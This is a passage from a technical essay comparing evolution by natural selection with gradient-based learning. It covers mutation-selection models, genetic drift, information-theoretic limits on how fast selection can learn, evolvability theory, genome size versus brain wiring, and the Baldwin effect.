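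Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on a network with 90 parameters that learned a sine wave. Under strict selection, the average parameters of 1,000 evolved networks closely followed those of a network trained by gradient descent. The same was true of a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, averaged over 100 runs. When they allowed some harmful mutations, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still approximated it.

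The set-up almost guarantees that the average accepted mutation aligns with the gradient. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and a tiny mutation changes the loss only through the slope, so only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another. Both efficient and very wasteful search methods can show this alignment.

The noise also differs from SGD's. SGD's noise comes from the random choice of examples in each mini-batch, so parameters that respond to the same examples receive correlated noise. Mutation noise in this model is independent for each parameter, including those that do not matter for the task.

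The argument extends from one network to a population if mutations are so rare that each spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises. It also holds when several mutations spread at once, provided the population reproduces sexually and keeps interbreeding, and no mutation changes another's effect on fitness. In both cases, the fitness function must stay fixed throughout.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) is one of two other results that derive gradient steps from population genetics. It studies algorithms that test random changes separately and keep the best. Kucharavy and colleagues include the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues in this class but exclude ES, because ES combines the scores of many candidates.

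Grimmer models an asexual population so large that chance averages out, and divides it on paper into small groups of relatives. If the variance within a group is $V$, its mean genotype $\phi$ changes by

$$\Delta \phi = V\,\nabla \ln F(\phi) + \xi$$

where $F$ is fitness and $\xi$ is random noise. The noise arises because the calculation follows one randomly chosen subgroup in each generation. Its covariance must equal the variance that mutation adds minus the growth in $V$. Following many such lineages and weighting them by their accumulated fitness recovers the whole population.

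The table sets out what each result needs.

| | Whitelam and colleagues | Kucharavy and colleagues | Grimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | One network | Many mutants of one parent | Effectively infinite and asexual |
| Mutation | Normal, equal in all directions | Random directions | Normal, equal in all directions |
| Selection | Accept or reject each mutant | Keep the best mutant | Offspring in proportion to fitness |
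| Fitness | Fixed function of the parameters | Smooth, with a non-zero slope | Independent of how common a genotype is |
| When the match holds | Mutations shrink to zero, average over runs | Number of mutants grows to infinity, steps shrink to zero | Each group varies little compared with the landscape's curvature |

Grimmer objects that Whitelam and colleagues borrow their acceptance rule from physics, where $\beta$ is the reciprocal of temperature, and considers the result useful to engineers but scientifically useless to evolutionary biologists. The objection is fair if the rule is treated as a model of organisms, but replacing the rule with population genetics still does not give the number of trials.

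### The same direction at very different costs

In Whitelam and colleagues' strict version, a trial moves the network by about $0.4\sigma$ along the gradient on average, however many parameters it has. For the network with 7,489 parameters, the mutation is about $87\sigma$ long, so evolution needs about 217 trials to get as far along the gradient as one gradient step of that length.

Curvature widens the gap, because a mutation must be far shorter than the best gradient step to avoid doing more harm than good. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the earlier calculation for one mutant at a time implies that matching the progress of one exact gradient step takes about 2.5 trials per parameter, or about 18,500 trials for this network.

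The experiments did not require this extra computation. With 90 parameters, ten mutations were equivalent to one gradient step, but Whitelam and colleagues had chosen very short gradient steps. Gradient descent gave the same results with a learning rate ten times as high. Their theorem matches the two paths only after rescaling time, so the match does not show how much computation each step takes.

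Approaching the limit in Kucharavy and colleagues' theorem can take even more evaluations. They give a formula for the chance that a random mutation lies within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 60 degrees, the chance is about one in 20 million with 100 parameters and about one in $10^{64}$ with 1,000. Selecting the best mutation and averaging mirrored pairs both converge to the gradient with unlimited candidates. But in 100 dimensions, averaging needs only 34 pairs, or 68 evaluations, to give an estimate about 60 degrees from the gradient, while selection needs millions of evaluations to find a mutation that close. Selection can still make progress without such a well-aligned mutation, since it can accumulate many poorly aligned ones.

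Grimmer's result likewise describes a step without measuring the work needed to produce it. A computer can simulate one lineage by calculating one gradient per generation, with backpropagation if the fitness function allows it. In the population that the equation describes, the gradient results from every birth and death in that generation. How well SGD simulates selection therefore doesn't show how efficiently selection finds the gradient.

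### Averaging, recombination and separate species

In ES, every candidate contributes to one new parameter vector, and all of the next candidates start from it. A population's mean in any one generation also combines all its members, but each organism inherits from its own parents rather than from that mean.

In an asexual population, this eventually undoes most of the averaging. All living members ultimately descend from a single ancestor, so they carry that lineage's useless mutations along with its useful ones. If two useful mutations arise in different lineages, one lineage usually displaces the other, and the lost mutation has to arise again. Biologists call this competition clonal interference. A genetic algorithm that copies its winners without crossover wastes trials in the same way.

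Recombination restores part of the benefit, because descendants can inherit both mutations. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, describe another advantage. If high fitness lies along a narrow ridge in many dimensions, a random mutation will probably move an offspring off it. Offspring that recombine the traits of parents on the ridge can stay on it, because they vary in the same directions as the population. In models with genes, this holds exactly only after recombination has broken down the correlations between genes, and they note that interactions between genes usually prevent that.

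Once speciation stops two groups from interbreeding, each has its own mean, covariance matrix and gradient. Neither can use mutations that arise in the other, so trials in one species do little to speed up adaptation in the other. Ten isolated species of 1,000 individuals each amount to ten searches with 1,000 candidates, not one search with 10,000. They may explore more peaks as a result, and each can adapt to a different environment.

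### Genetic drift

Lande's equation gives the expected response. In a finite population, luck also affects who reproduces, and the resulting random change is called genetic drift. In simulations of selection on body size, *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II* adds drift by shifting the mean traits at random in every generation, with covariance $G/N_e$. The effective population size $N_e$ is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. It was about 25 in that experiment, so the typical random shift was about a fifth of a genetic standard deviation.

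These random shifts partly cancel over time, like the noise left in ES updates, so even weak selection on a trait can eventually have a detectable effect.

For a single new mutation, luck matters more. In the Moran model, in which one individual reproduces and another dies at each step, a mutation with selective advantage $s$ in a population of $N$ spreads to everyone with probability

$$\frac{1 - 1/(1+s)}{1 - 1/(1+s)^N}$$

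A neutral mutation spreads with probability $1/N$. The next table divides the first probability by the second, so a value of 1 means selection makes no difference.

| Advantage | Population of 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.01% | 1.005 | 1.6 | 100 |

Selection starts to matter when $s$ is about $1/N$. Below that, drift outweighs selection, so a slightly useful mutation does not reliably spread more than a useless one. Kucharavy and colleagues therefore assume in their model that $Ns$ is much greater than 1.

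Most improvements disappear while still rare, even those well above the threshold. Otwinowski and LaMont note that a genotype with a 1% advantage has a 99% chance of going extinct, so it must arise about 100 times on average before it takes over. An engineer can avoid many of these losses by saving promising candidates and retesting them, as Such and colleagues did with their ten best networks. Otwinowski and LaMont recommend deterministic selection in optimization for the same reason.

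Drift may sometimes help a population cross a region of low fitness, but a population can cross a flat region without it. Grimmer shows that mutation alone can spread a very large population through a maze of equally fit genotypes until some descendants find the exit.

### Variation that runs out and changes shape

ES draws fresh noise in every direction for each update, whereas natural selection can act only on differences that already exist in the population. If every member is identical, even the steepest fitness slope produces no response.

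In Grimmer's model, a lineage starts from one individual and so has no variance. Mutation raises the variance to $\mu^2$ after one generation, $2\mu^2$ after two and $3\mu^2$ after three, so the lineage responds more and more strongly to the same slope until curvature starts to matter. A population with little variation takes longer to move a given distance, because it keeps producing offspring but hardly moves each generation.

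Selection also uses up variation. For a population with normally distributed traits near a peak and no new mutations, Otwinowski and LaMont give the covariance matrix after time $t$ as

$$\Sigma_t^{-1} = \Sigma_0^{-1} + tC$$

where $C$ is the curvature of the fitness landscape. Take a single trait with a starting variance of 1 and a curvature of 0.1 per generation. After 10 generations the variance has halved and the mean has covered half the distance to the peak. After 90 generations the mean has covered 90% of the distance, but the variance is down to a tenth.

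This loss of variation can make selection more like Newton's method than plain gradient ascent. Variation disappears fastest in the directions where the fitness landscape curves most sharply, which shortens later steps in those directions, and the total movement approaches one Newton step. The calculation no longer holds when the number of variants is limited, because selection can only make the best existing variant more common and cannot produce a trait value that no member of the population has.

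Long-term predictions from Lande's equation must therefore account for changes in $G$ as well as in the gradient. *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* derives equations in which the covariance matrix depends on genotype frequencies, which selection and drift keep changing. A correlation that slows adaptation now may weaken later, so we can learn little from the finches' 1970s correlations about which bills they could evolve over a million years.

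### Fitness that depends on others

Random variation in conditions from one generation to the next fits the gradient picture well. Each generation is like a mini-batch, and Grimmer's lineages climb the average of log fitness over those conditions. When conditions change permanently, earlier adaptations can lose their value, and the population uses some of its trials to adapt again.

Competition can break the picture altogether. Suppose that trees gain light by being taller than their neighbours but pay for every metre of trunk. For a tree of height $z$ in a forest with mean height $\bar z$, let

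$$\ln W = 0.3\,(z - \bar z) - 0.1\,z$$

Each additional metre of height raises a tree's own log fitness by 0.2, so selection favours taller trees. But when the whole forest grows by a metre, no tree gains any light and each uses more resources, so log mean fitness falls by 0.1. Selection therefore moves the population directly down the gradient of mean fitness. Lande's gradient form fails in this case, though the Price equation still holds.

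Counting trials per unit of progress requires a fixed scale of progress, such as test accuracy or a game score. These trees make progress if the scale is height, but their mean fitness declines steadily over the same generations. An engineer who trains game-playing agents against one another has a similar problem, but can test them against a fixed set of old opponents. A forest has no equivalent test, so any estimate of how efficiently it evolved depends on the goal the estimator chooses.

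## Limits on how fast selection can learn

Even when the goal stays fixed, a population can adapt only as fast as births and deaths provide information about which genes work. If a parent has $k$ offspring, each equally likely to be the best, and only the best survives, identifying the survivor takes $\log_2 k$ bits. Selection therefore provides at most one bit with two offspring and ten bits with 1,024. The same limit applies to algorithms, so picking only the best of the 10,000 candidates that Zhang and colleagues tested at each update would provide at most 13.3 bits.

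The gradient in that experiment had over three million entries, one per parameter, but the 50 labels behind it, drawn from ten classes, contain at most 166 bits of information. Backpropagation computes what the labels imply for each parameter, without adding information about handwriting. A fitness score only measures how well a whole candidate did, and survival is coarser still, with one outcome for a whole lifetime.

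### The cost of replacing a gene

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how many deaths it takes for a better version of a gene (an allele) to replace the old one. The simplest case is an organism with one copy of each gene. Let $p$ be the new allele's share of the population and $s$ its advantage. In each generation, a fraction $s(1-p)$ of the population dies because of the old allele, and $p$ grows by about $sp(1-p)$. Adding up the deaths, in multiples of the population size, gives

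$$\int s(1-p)\,dt = \int_{p_0}^{1} \frac{dp}{p} = -\ln p_0$$

where $p_0$ is the starting share. The advantage $s$ cancels, so stronger selection causes the same number of deaths in less time. An allele that starts in one organism in a million costs 13.8 times the population size, and about twice that in organisms with two copies of each gene. Haldane took 30 as a typical figure. If selection for the new allele removes a tenth of each generation, the replacement takes 300 generations. Nunney restates the result as a long-term limit of one substitution per 300 generations.

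In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura converted this cost into bits by defining genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a result would arise by chance. An allele with starting share $p_0$ takes over by luck alone with probability $p_0$, so its success adds $-\log_2 p_0$ bits. Its spread requires deaths equal to $-\ln p_0$ times the population size, or 0.69 times the population size per bit. Kimura put the loss of fitness from ongoing substitutions at 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to 0.29 bits. At that rate, animals would have accumulated around $10^8$ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

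Haldane's cost of selection limits the speed of evolution only if selection on different genes requires separate deaths. When an organism with ten bad alleles dies, its death removes all ten. In *Solutions to the Cost-of-Selection Dilemma*, Grant and Flake (1974) listed several ways around the limit, some of which depend on gene interaction or linkage and others on population size and structure. They considered the necessary conditions "not unusual in higher organisms".

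### Worden's speed limit

Robert Worden published another limit in 1995, on how fast selection can increase the information expressed in an organism's traits. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates and defends it. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes every eye blue, the species gains one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. With $N$ offspring per mating pair, the long-term gain is at most about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and 3.3 for 20.

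All of an organism's traits share this total, so Worden expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. With 20-year generations, it would have gained under 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes) in the past two million years. Worden concludes that the human brain has very little design information beyond what mammalian brains already had.

Worden acknowledges that the proof is not rigorous, and that a species can temporarily exceed the limit by recovering a trait it had lost. For example, if moles had lost their eyes but kept the genes for them, they could regain this complex organ in a few generations.

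### What recombination adds

David MacKay used a simple model to reach a very different result in a 1999 paper and again in his 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*.

1. Each genome has $G$ sites, and each site is either good or bad. Fitness is the number of good sites.
2. The population doubles through reproduction. In the asexual version, each child is a copy of one parent with random mutations. In the sexual version, it gets about half of its sites from each of two parents.
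3. The fitter half survives and produces the next generation.

Suppose a share $f$ of the sites in a sexual population are good. If they are randomly combined, the number of good sites varies between individuals with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Gf(1-f)}$, like the number of heads in $G$ tosses of a biased coin. The fitter half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection raises the mean by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{G}$. Selection also narrows the spread, but recombination restores most of it in the next generation. Once the two effects balance, the gain per generation is about

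$$\Delta F \approx 0.62\sqrt{G f(1-f)}$$

In an asexual population, only mutation creates new variation. Once more than half of the sites are good, random mutations do more harm than good on average. If each child has $n$ mutations, the spread of scores grows as $\sqrt{n}$, but the average damage grows as $n$. A small number of mutations is therefore best, and the population gains at most about one good site per generation.

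For a genome with $10^8$ relevant sites, half of them good at the start, the standard deviation in the number of good sites is 5,000. In the sexual population, the first round of selection adds about 4,000 good sites, and later rounds add about 3,100 each until $f$ rises substantially. The population reaches a perfect genome in roughly 25,000 generations. The asexual population gains one good site per generation, so it needs 50 million generations.

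MacKay counts each good site as a bit, but half the sites in a random genome are good by chance. A stricter measure is how far selection has narrowed down the possible genomes, which is $G(1-h(f))$ bits if the sites are independent, where $h(f)$ is the entropy of a single site (1 bit at $f = 0.5$ and 0 at $f = 1$). After the first generation $f$ is 0.50004, and the gain by this measure is 0.46 bits, whatever the length of the genome. That is within the older limits, and the rate then climbs quickly.

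| Share of good sites | Good sites gained per generation | Bits gained per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 3,118 | 180 |
| 60% | 3,056 | 1,790 |
| 75% | 2,701 | 4,280 |
| 90% | 1,871 | 5,930 |
| 99% | 621 | 4,110 |

Over the whole run, the sexual population gains $10^8$ bits in 25,000 generations, an average of about 4,000 per generation. So the choice of definition doesn't explain the disagreement with Worden.

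The model's assumptions favour fast evolution. Both versions of every site are common at the start, so selection can act on existing alleles without good ones having to arise first. The population must also be large, because one good site gives an advantage of only about 0.012%. In a population much smaller than 8,000, genetic drift outweighs selection at each site and many good versions disappear. The model also uses truncation selection, which leaves no room for luck in who survives. If genes explained only a tenth of the variation in the trait that determines survival, the first generation would gain about 1,300 sites instead of 4,000.

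### Is additive fitness realistic?

Worden mainly objects to the assumption that the effects of genes simply add together, calling it "absurd". Whether a protein folds properly depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme is missing. Fitness is therefore more like a product than a sum.

Multiplying fitness effects across sites does not by itself change MacKay's result, because truncation selection depends only on how individuals rank. If every bad site multiplies fitness by 0.99, the individual with the most good sites still ranks first, so the same half survives. The result does change if some bad sites are lethal, or if a site is good only in combination with others. If a protein did not work at all until dozens of sites were right, selection could not favor versions with only some of those sites right.

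MacKay assumed only that many small changes to an existing genome combine approximately additively. Evidence from breeding supports this over moderate periods. According to Barton's *The “New Synthesis”* (2022), artificial selection on almost any trait produces a steady response for at least hundreds of generations if the population is large enough, mostly by reshuffling variation present at the start. But Barton doubts that the standard model of many tiny effects holds over evolutionary timescales. MacKay's rate is therefore plausible for refining a working design when there is plenty of variation, but much less plausible for inventing a new one.

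Worden also objects that MacKay never properly defines information, since only a privileged observer could tell good sites from bad ones. There is still no single accepted definition. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes a measure based on the correlations that selection creates between organisms and their environments.

### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by comparing evolution with and without selection, which avoids the need for a privileged observer. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability distribution of where a population ends up under selection and the distribution under mutation and drift alone. The divergence is zero if selection has no effect on the outcome, and $2n$ bits if selection fixes $n$ nucleotides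 that would otherwise be random.

They prove that in one generation the information $D$ about the state of a population can grow by at most

$$\Delta D \le k N \langle C \rangle, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g$$

Here $N$ is the population size, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents of each child. $C$ is the cost of selection, $x_g$ is the share of genotype $g$, $w_g$ is its relative fitness, and the angle brackets mean an average over possible population states. If only the better half reproduces, those individuals have a relative fitness of 2 and $C$ is one bit. Selection can't specify genotypes or traits more precisely than it controls the population, so the limits on both follow.

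The new bound is $N$ times looser than the early ones because each of the $N$ births can convey information. If a new allele has a single copy in a population of 100, and selection is so strong that only its carrier can reproduce, the allele takes over in one generation. The cost of selection and the information gained are both $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits. The bound would allow a gain of 664 bits, but every birth conveys the same information. Under weak selection, the information from different births overlaps less, and a population can gain up to $N$ bits per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues use this to explain why Kimura's and Worden's limits were so strict. Both ignored chance, and so effectively described strong selection.

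Recombination matters because information from different births must end up in the same descendants. Barton states that the maximum rate grows in proportion to the effective population size in sexual populations, but only in proportion to its logarithm in asexual ones. Increasing the effective population size from a thousand to a million would therefore raise the limit a thousandfold in a sexual population but only double it in an asexual one.

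Hledík and colleagues illustrate how loose the bound is with an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits. Selection could then gain 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's rate, and specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

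The bound also applies to genetic algorithms, where $N$ is the number of fitness evaluations per generation. An algorithm that breeds from the better half of its population gains at most one bit per evaluation without crossover and two bits with it. In the human example, each individual contributes 0.06 bits.

### Holding information against mutation

A perfectly adapted population still needs selection, because mutation keeps damaging what it has learned. Hledík and colleagues found no general bound on how much information a population can maintain at a given cost, but they solved the case of one site with two versions. If $\mu$ is the mutation rate per site, the information maintained per unit of cost is

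$$\frac{\ln 2}{\mu} \ \text{under strong selection}, \qquad \frac{N}{\mu\,(1+4N\mu)} \ \text{under weak selection}$$

Strong selection removes each harmful mutation as soon as it appears, so the site almost always carries the good version. Weak selection makes that version only somewhat more common, but it eliminates far fewer individuals.

In a simulation with 1,000 sites, 40 individuals and free recombination, the population maintained 88 bits of information, with the good version present at each site only about two thirds of the time. Maintaining this information took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation, about a fiftieth of what strong selection would need for the same amount. When Hledík and colleagues turned recombination off in a larger simulation, the population maintained less information for any given amount of selection.

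In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins studied the same problem through a thought experiment. A geneticist in prison can communicate only by breeding wild fruit flies and releasing them. A colleague outside catches one fly and reads its genome. The longest message that can be sent this way is the most information that selection can maintain in each fly's genome despite mutation.

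With a mutation rate $u$ per site, a population that keeps a short genome free of errors can hold about $0.69/u$ bits, or 693 bits at $u = 0.001$. A sexual population with a very long genome can hold about $0.115/u^2$ bits, or 115,000 at the same rate, by making each of a huge number of sites slightly more likely to be right. This resembles an error-correcting code, which spreads a message over many unreliable symbols. The calculation assumes that each child draws its sites from the whole parent population, and the capacity is somewhat lower with only two parents. An asexual population of size $N$ can hold only on the order of $\log(N)/u$ bits, or a few thousand for 500 flies at the same mutation rate.

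For most real species, these formulas give capacities well above the size of the genome, so genome length, linkage or interactions between genes probably set the limit first. But maintenance still affects how to count evolution's trials. If a species stays the same for a million years, its births and deaths in that time were not all wasted, because selection needed some of them to stop the species from getting worse.

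### Which functions selection can learn at all

Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability (2009) asks which behaviours a population can learn in a feasible time, rather than how many bits it gains. Let $f(x)$ be the ideal response, +1 or −1, to each situation $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the response that the organism's genes produce. Its performance is the average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\,r(x)\right]$$

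which is 1 for perfect responses and 0 for coin tosses. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection favours those that perform better over a limited number of situations. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to perfect for every function in the class, using numbers of generations, variants and situations that grow at most polynomially with the number of inputs.

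In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can learn from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner chooses a function $\phi$ and receives an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)f(x)]$, but never sees an individual example. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both directions of the proof. It is easy to show that evolvable classes can be learned this way, since an organism's performance is itself a correlation of this kind. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that Feldman proved the converse by constructing an evolutionary algorithm that simulates the queries. The theorem allows the theorist to design the mutations, so it does not show that evolution through random changes to DNA can learn every such class.

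According to *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), Valiant proved that selection can learn simple AND and OR rules if all inputs are equally likely, but cannot learn parity functions. A parity function depends on whether an odd number of switches in some hidden set are on. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a rule that includes 49 of the 50 right switches performs no better than random guessing. With 100 switches there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets, and fitness does not measure how close a candidate is to the right one. Labelled examples make the problem easy because each one gives an equation about the hidden set, and standard algebra can usually find the set from slightly more than 100 of them.

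Selection also fails on some less contrived problems if it must work for every distribution of inputs. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, lists two classes of functions that selection cannot learn even slightly better than chance under that requirement: linear separators and decision lists. Linear separators add up weighted inputs and respond if the total passes a threshold, like a single artificial neuron. Decision lists are chains of if-then rules. Efficient algorithms can learn both from labelled examples.

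Some of these barriers come from how the theory scores performance. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) describes Michael's result that decision lists become evolvable when organisms can give graded responses and fitness depends on the squared error. Slow change in the environment is less of a barrier, since *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that evolvable classes remain evolvable when the ideal function gradually shifts.

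Parity is a poor argument for gradient descent, however. If a network outputs $r_\theta(x)$ and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta \nabla r_\theta\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f\,\nabla r_\theta\right]$$

Only the second term depends on the right answers, and it is a list of correlations with $f$, one per parameter. So a gradient averaged over many examples is equivalent to $d$ correlational queries, whereas one fitness evaluation is equivalent to one. Backpropagation obtains these correlations with far less computation, but they are still only correlations, so averaged gradients also reveal almost nothing about a large parity function. The algebraic method succeeds because it uses individual examples. Feldman and Valiant describe evolution as a constrained form of learning, and note that attempts to find "some mystical extra power" in it have not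 succeeded.

Evolvability theory treats any polynomial amount of resources as feasible, so it cannot show how inefficient selection is on the problems it can solve. A method that needs a million times as many trials as another can still be in the same class.

### How much of the slowness comes from the feedback

In MacKay's model, a population of 100,000 produces 200,000 offspring per generation, and half of them die. The record of which offspring survive contains at most 200,000 bits. This limit comes from the feedback, not from how selection uses it, so an engineer who could observe only survival would face the same limit, even with every genome on file and unlimited computing power.

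But selection can fall far below the ceiling. With $10^8$ sites, three quarters of them good, the sexual population gains about 4,280 bits per generation, or 2% of the maximum. An asexual population that gains one good site adds about 1.6 bits, less than a thousandth of 1%. Even the sexual population's 2% is optimistic for a real species, given the assumptions about luck and existing variation. So evolution is slow both because the feedback is poor and because populations use it inefficiently, and for asexual organisms this inefficiency can be enormous.

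Engineers can also collect richer feedback. An animal that hunts for ten years has thousands of successes and failures, but selection acts only on their combined effect on its offspring. An off-policy learner could train on each attempt separately. The bounds in this section count organisms, not the computation inside them. A bacterium that lives for an hour and an elephant that lives for 60 years each supply one survival outcome, though the elephant's brain has done a vast amount of computation.

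## What evolution searched over: genomes that build learning brains

Most of the experiments so far evolved a network's weights directly and scored the network without letting it learn. Natural selection instead changes a genome, which directs the growth of a brain that learns for a lifetime before selection acts on the result. A ratio measured by mutating weights is therefore a poor guide to how much search it takes to evolve brains, because evolution searched over far fewer variables and every individual it evaluated could learn.

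### The sizes of genomes and brains

In a very small animal, genes could specify every connection between neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons). A full table of which neurons connect would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

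The human genome is much too small to specify every connection in the brain. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) assumes 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Naming the target of one synapse takes 37 bits, so a complete wiring list takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits (0.75 gigabytes), so the list is about 600,000 times larger than the genome.

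Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collects published estimates ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. With 86 billion neurons, and each synapse shared by two of them, the human brain would have between 43 trillion and 1.3 quadrillion synapses. Even the lowest figure is far more than the genome could list, so the genome must contain rules for growing a brain rather than a wiring diagram.

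Much of the genome also seems to have little effect on fitness. Biologists estimate how much of it matters by looking for DNA that has changed less than chance would predict, which is a sign of purifying selection, the removal of harmful mutations. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* puts the estimates from such studies at 3–15%. The ENCODE project arrived at 80%, but it counted all DNA with biochemical activity. *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover* points out that much of that activity may make no difference to the organism. About 1% of the genome codes for proteins.

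### Which number belongs in the dimension penalty

Matching the progress of one exact gradient step takes about 2.5 trials per parameter, by the earlier calculation for testing one mutant at a time, if fitness curves equally in every direction. The table applies that rule to several possible counts of evolution's "parameters". The 8.2% figure comes from *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, which measured selection against insertions and deletions. The 13% and the count of strongly constrained bases come from *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, which compared 240 species of mammals.

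| What counts as a parameter | Number | Trials to match one gradient step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 250 trillion |
| All base pairs | 3 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Bases under some constraint (13%) | 370 million | 930 million |
| Bases constrained against insertions and deletions (8.2%) | 253 million | 630 million |
| Most strongly constrained bases (3.5%) | 101 million | 250 million |
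| Protein-coding bases (about 1%) | 30 million | 75 million |

The choice changes the penalty by a factor of about three million. Nearly all of that comes from counting base pairs instead of synapses, so the dispute over how much of the genome is functional matters much less here.

Synapses are the wrong count for natural selection, because human genes do not set them one by one. Constrained bases are a better choice, though probably still too many. They serve the whole body, and only some of them affect the brain. Constraint also measures where a mutation would do harm today, which is different from how many positions had to change to turn an ancestor's brain into a human one. And the effective dimension could be lower again, if most of those changes mattered little. (There is an error in the other direction too: comparisons across many mammals miss some sequence that matters only in the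 human lineage.)

The trial counts are only illustrative, because a DNA base has four possible values and no gradient, and a sexually reproducing population tests changes at many sites at once.

The smaller search also restricts evolution to brains that some set of growth rules can produce, whereas backpropagation can adjust every weight separately. How much this restriction matters depends on how well a network specified by a short genome can perform.

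### Few genes, many weights

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They gave each neuron in a classifier a ten-bit label. A much smaller "genomic" network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the classifier's weights. A genomic network with 1,973 parameters produced a classifier with 636,010 parameters that recognised 94% of test digits before any training of its own. A randomly initialised classifier starts at 10% and reaches about 98% after about 20 passes through the training data. Even a genomic network with 613 parameters produced a classifier that started at 79%.

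On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. During training, these networks improved along the same curve as randomly initialized ones, so the genome gave them a head start but did not make them learn faster.

One change to a genomic network alters many weights at once. This leaves fewer directions to test, but a change that improves one part of the classifier can damage another.

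The experiment is good evidence that short genomes for these tasks exist, but it doesn't show how many births evolution would need to find them, because gradient descent did all the searching. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the classifier briefly, trained the genomic network to reproduce the learned weights, generated a new classifier from it, and repeated this 500 times. Each round wrote what the classifier had learned back into its genome. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) had explained why this would be hard for organisms, which would have to work backwards through development from a learned trait to the genes that would produce it.

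### A needle in a haystack

Learning can affect evolution even if nothing learned passes into the genes. If animals that quickly learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, genes that make the behaviour easier to learn will spread, and after many generations it may become innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

Hinton and Nowlan simulated an extreme case. A network has 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2<sup>20</sup> settings (about a million) is useful. A setting with 19 connections right scores no better than one with none right. Each connection has a gene that sets it correctly, sets it wrongly, or leaves it for the individual to learn.

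Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, describe the rest of the design. The population has 1,000 members. At the start, a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are open. Each individual makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections and stops if it finds the right combination. If that takes $g$ guesses, its fitness is

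$$w = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1000}\right)$$

An individual born with the right setting scores 20, one that finds it on guess 500 scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1. Offspring inherit a mix of their two parents' genes but none of their parents' guesses.

A single wrong gene makes success impossible, and only about three of the first 1,000 individuals have no wrong genes. Among those few, individuals with more correct genes have fewer connections to guess, so they tend to succeed sooner and leave more offspring. Learning therefore lets selection favor partly correct genomes, which would have no advantage without it. *How to Shift Bias* gives the average fitness after 50 generations as 11.6, compared with about 1 expected without learning.

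Hinton and Nowlan concluded that one learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing and testing a new organism. Fifty generations contain 50,000 births, about a twentieth of the million or so settings that blind guessing would need to try on average. But those 50,000 individuals could make up to 50 million guesses in total. Learning reduced the number of births by using many more trials, which is worthwhile only because a guess takes far fewer resources than a birth.

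### Disputes over the simulation

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if a correct genotype arose, mating would break it up faster than it could spread.

Santos and colleagues showed that this argument is wrong. When a correct individual mates with a random one, the child is also correct about one time in 19. The correct individual is 20 times as fit as its rivals, so it mates often enough to leave more than one correct child on average, and the genotype spreads. In simulations without learning, with half of all genes correct at the start, the correct genotype took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. With a population of about 10,000, it was almost certain to take over.

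Fontanari and Santos (2017) also argued, in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, that the original simulation showed that selection favours the ability to learn, but not that learned behaviour becomes innate, because many genes were still open when it ended. In one repeat of the run, every individual had an open gene at the same one of the 20 positions by generation 91. Because there was no mutation, the full solution could never become innate after that.

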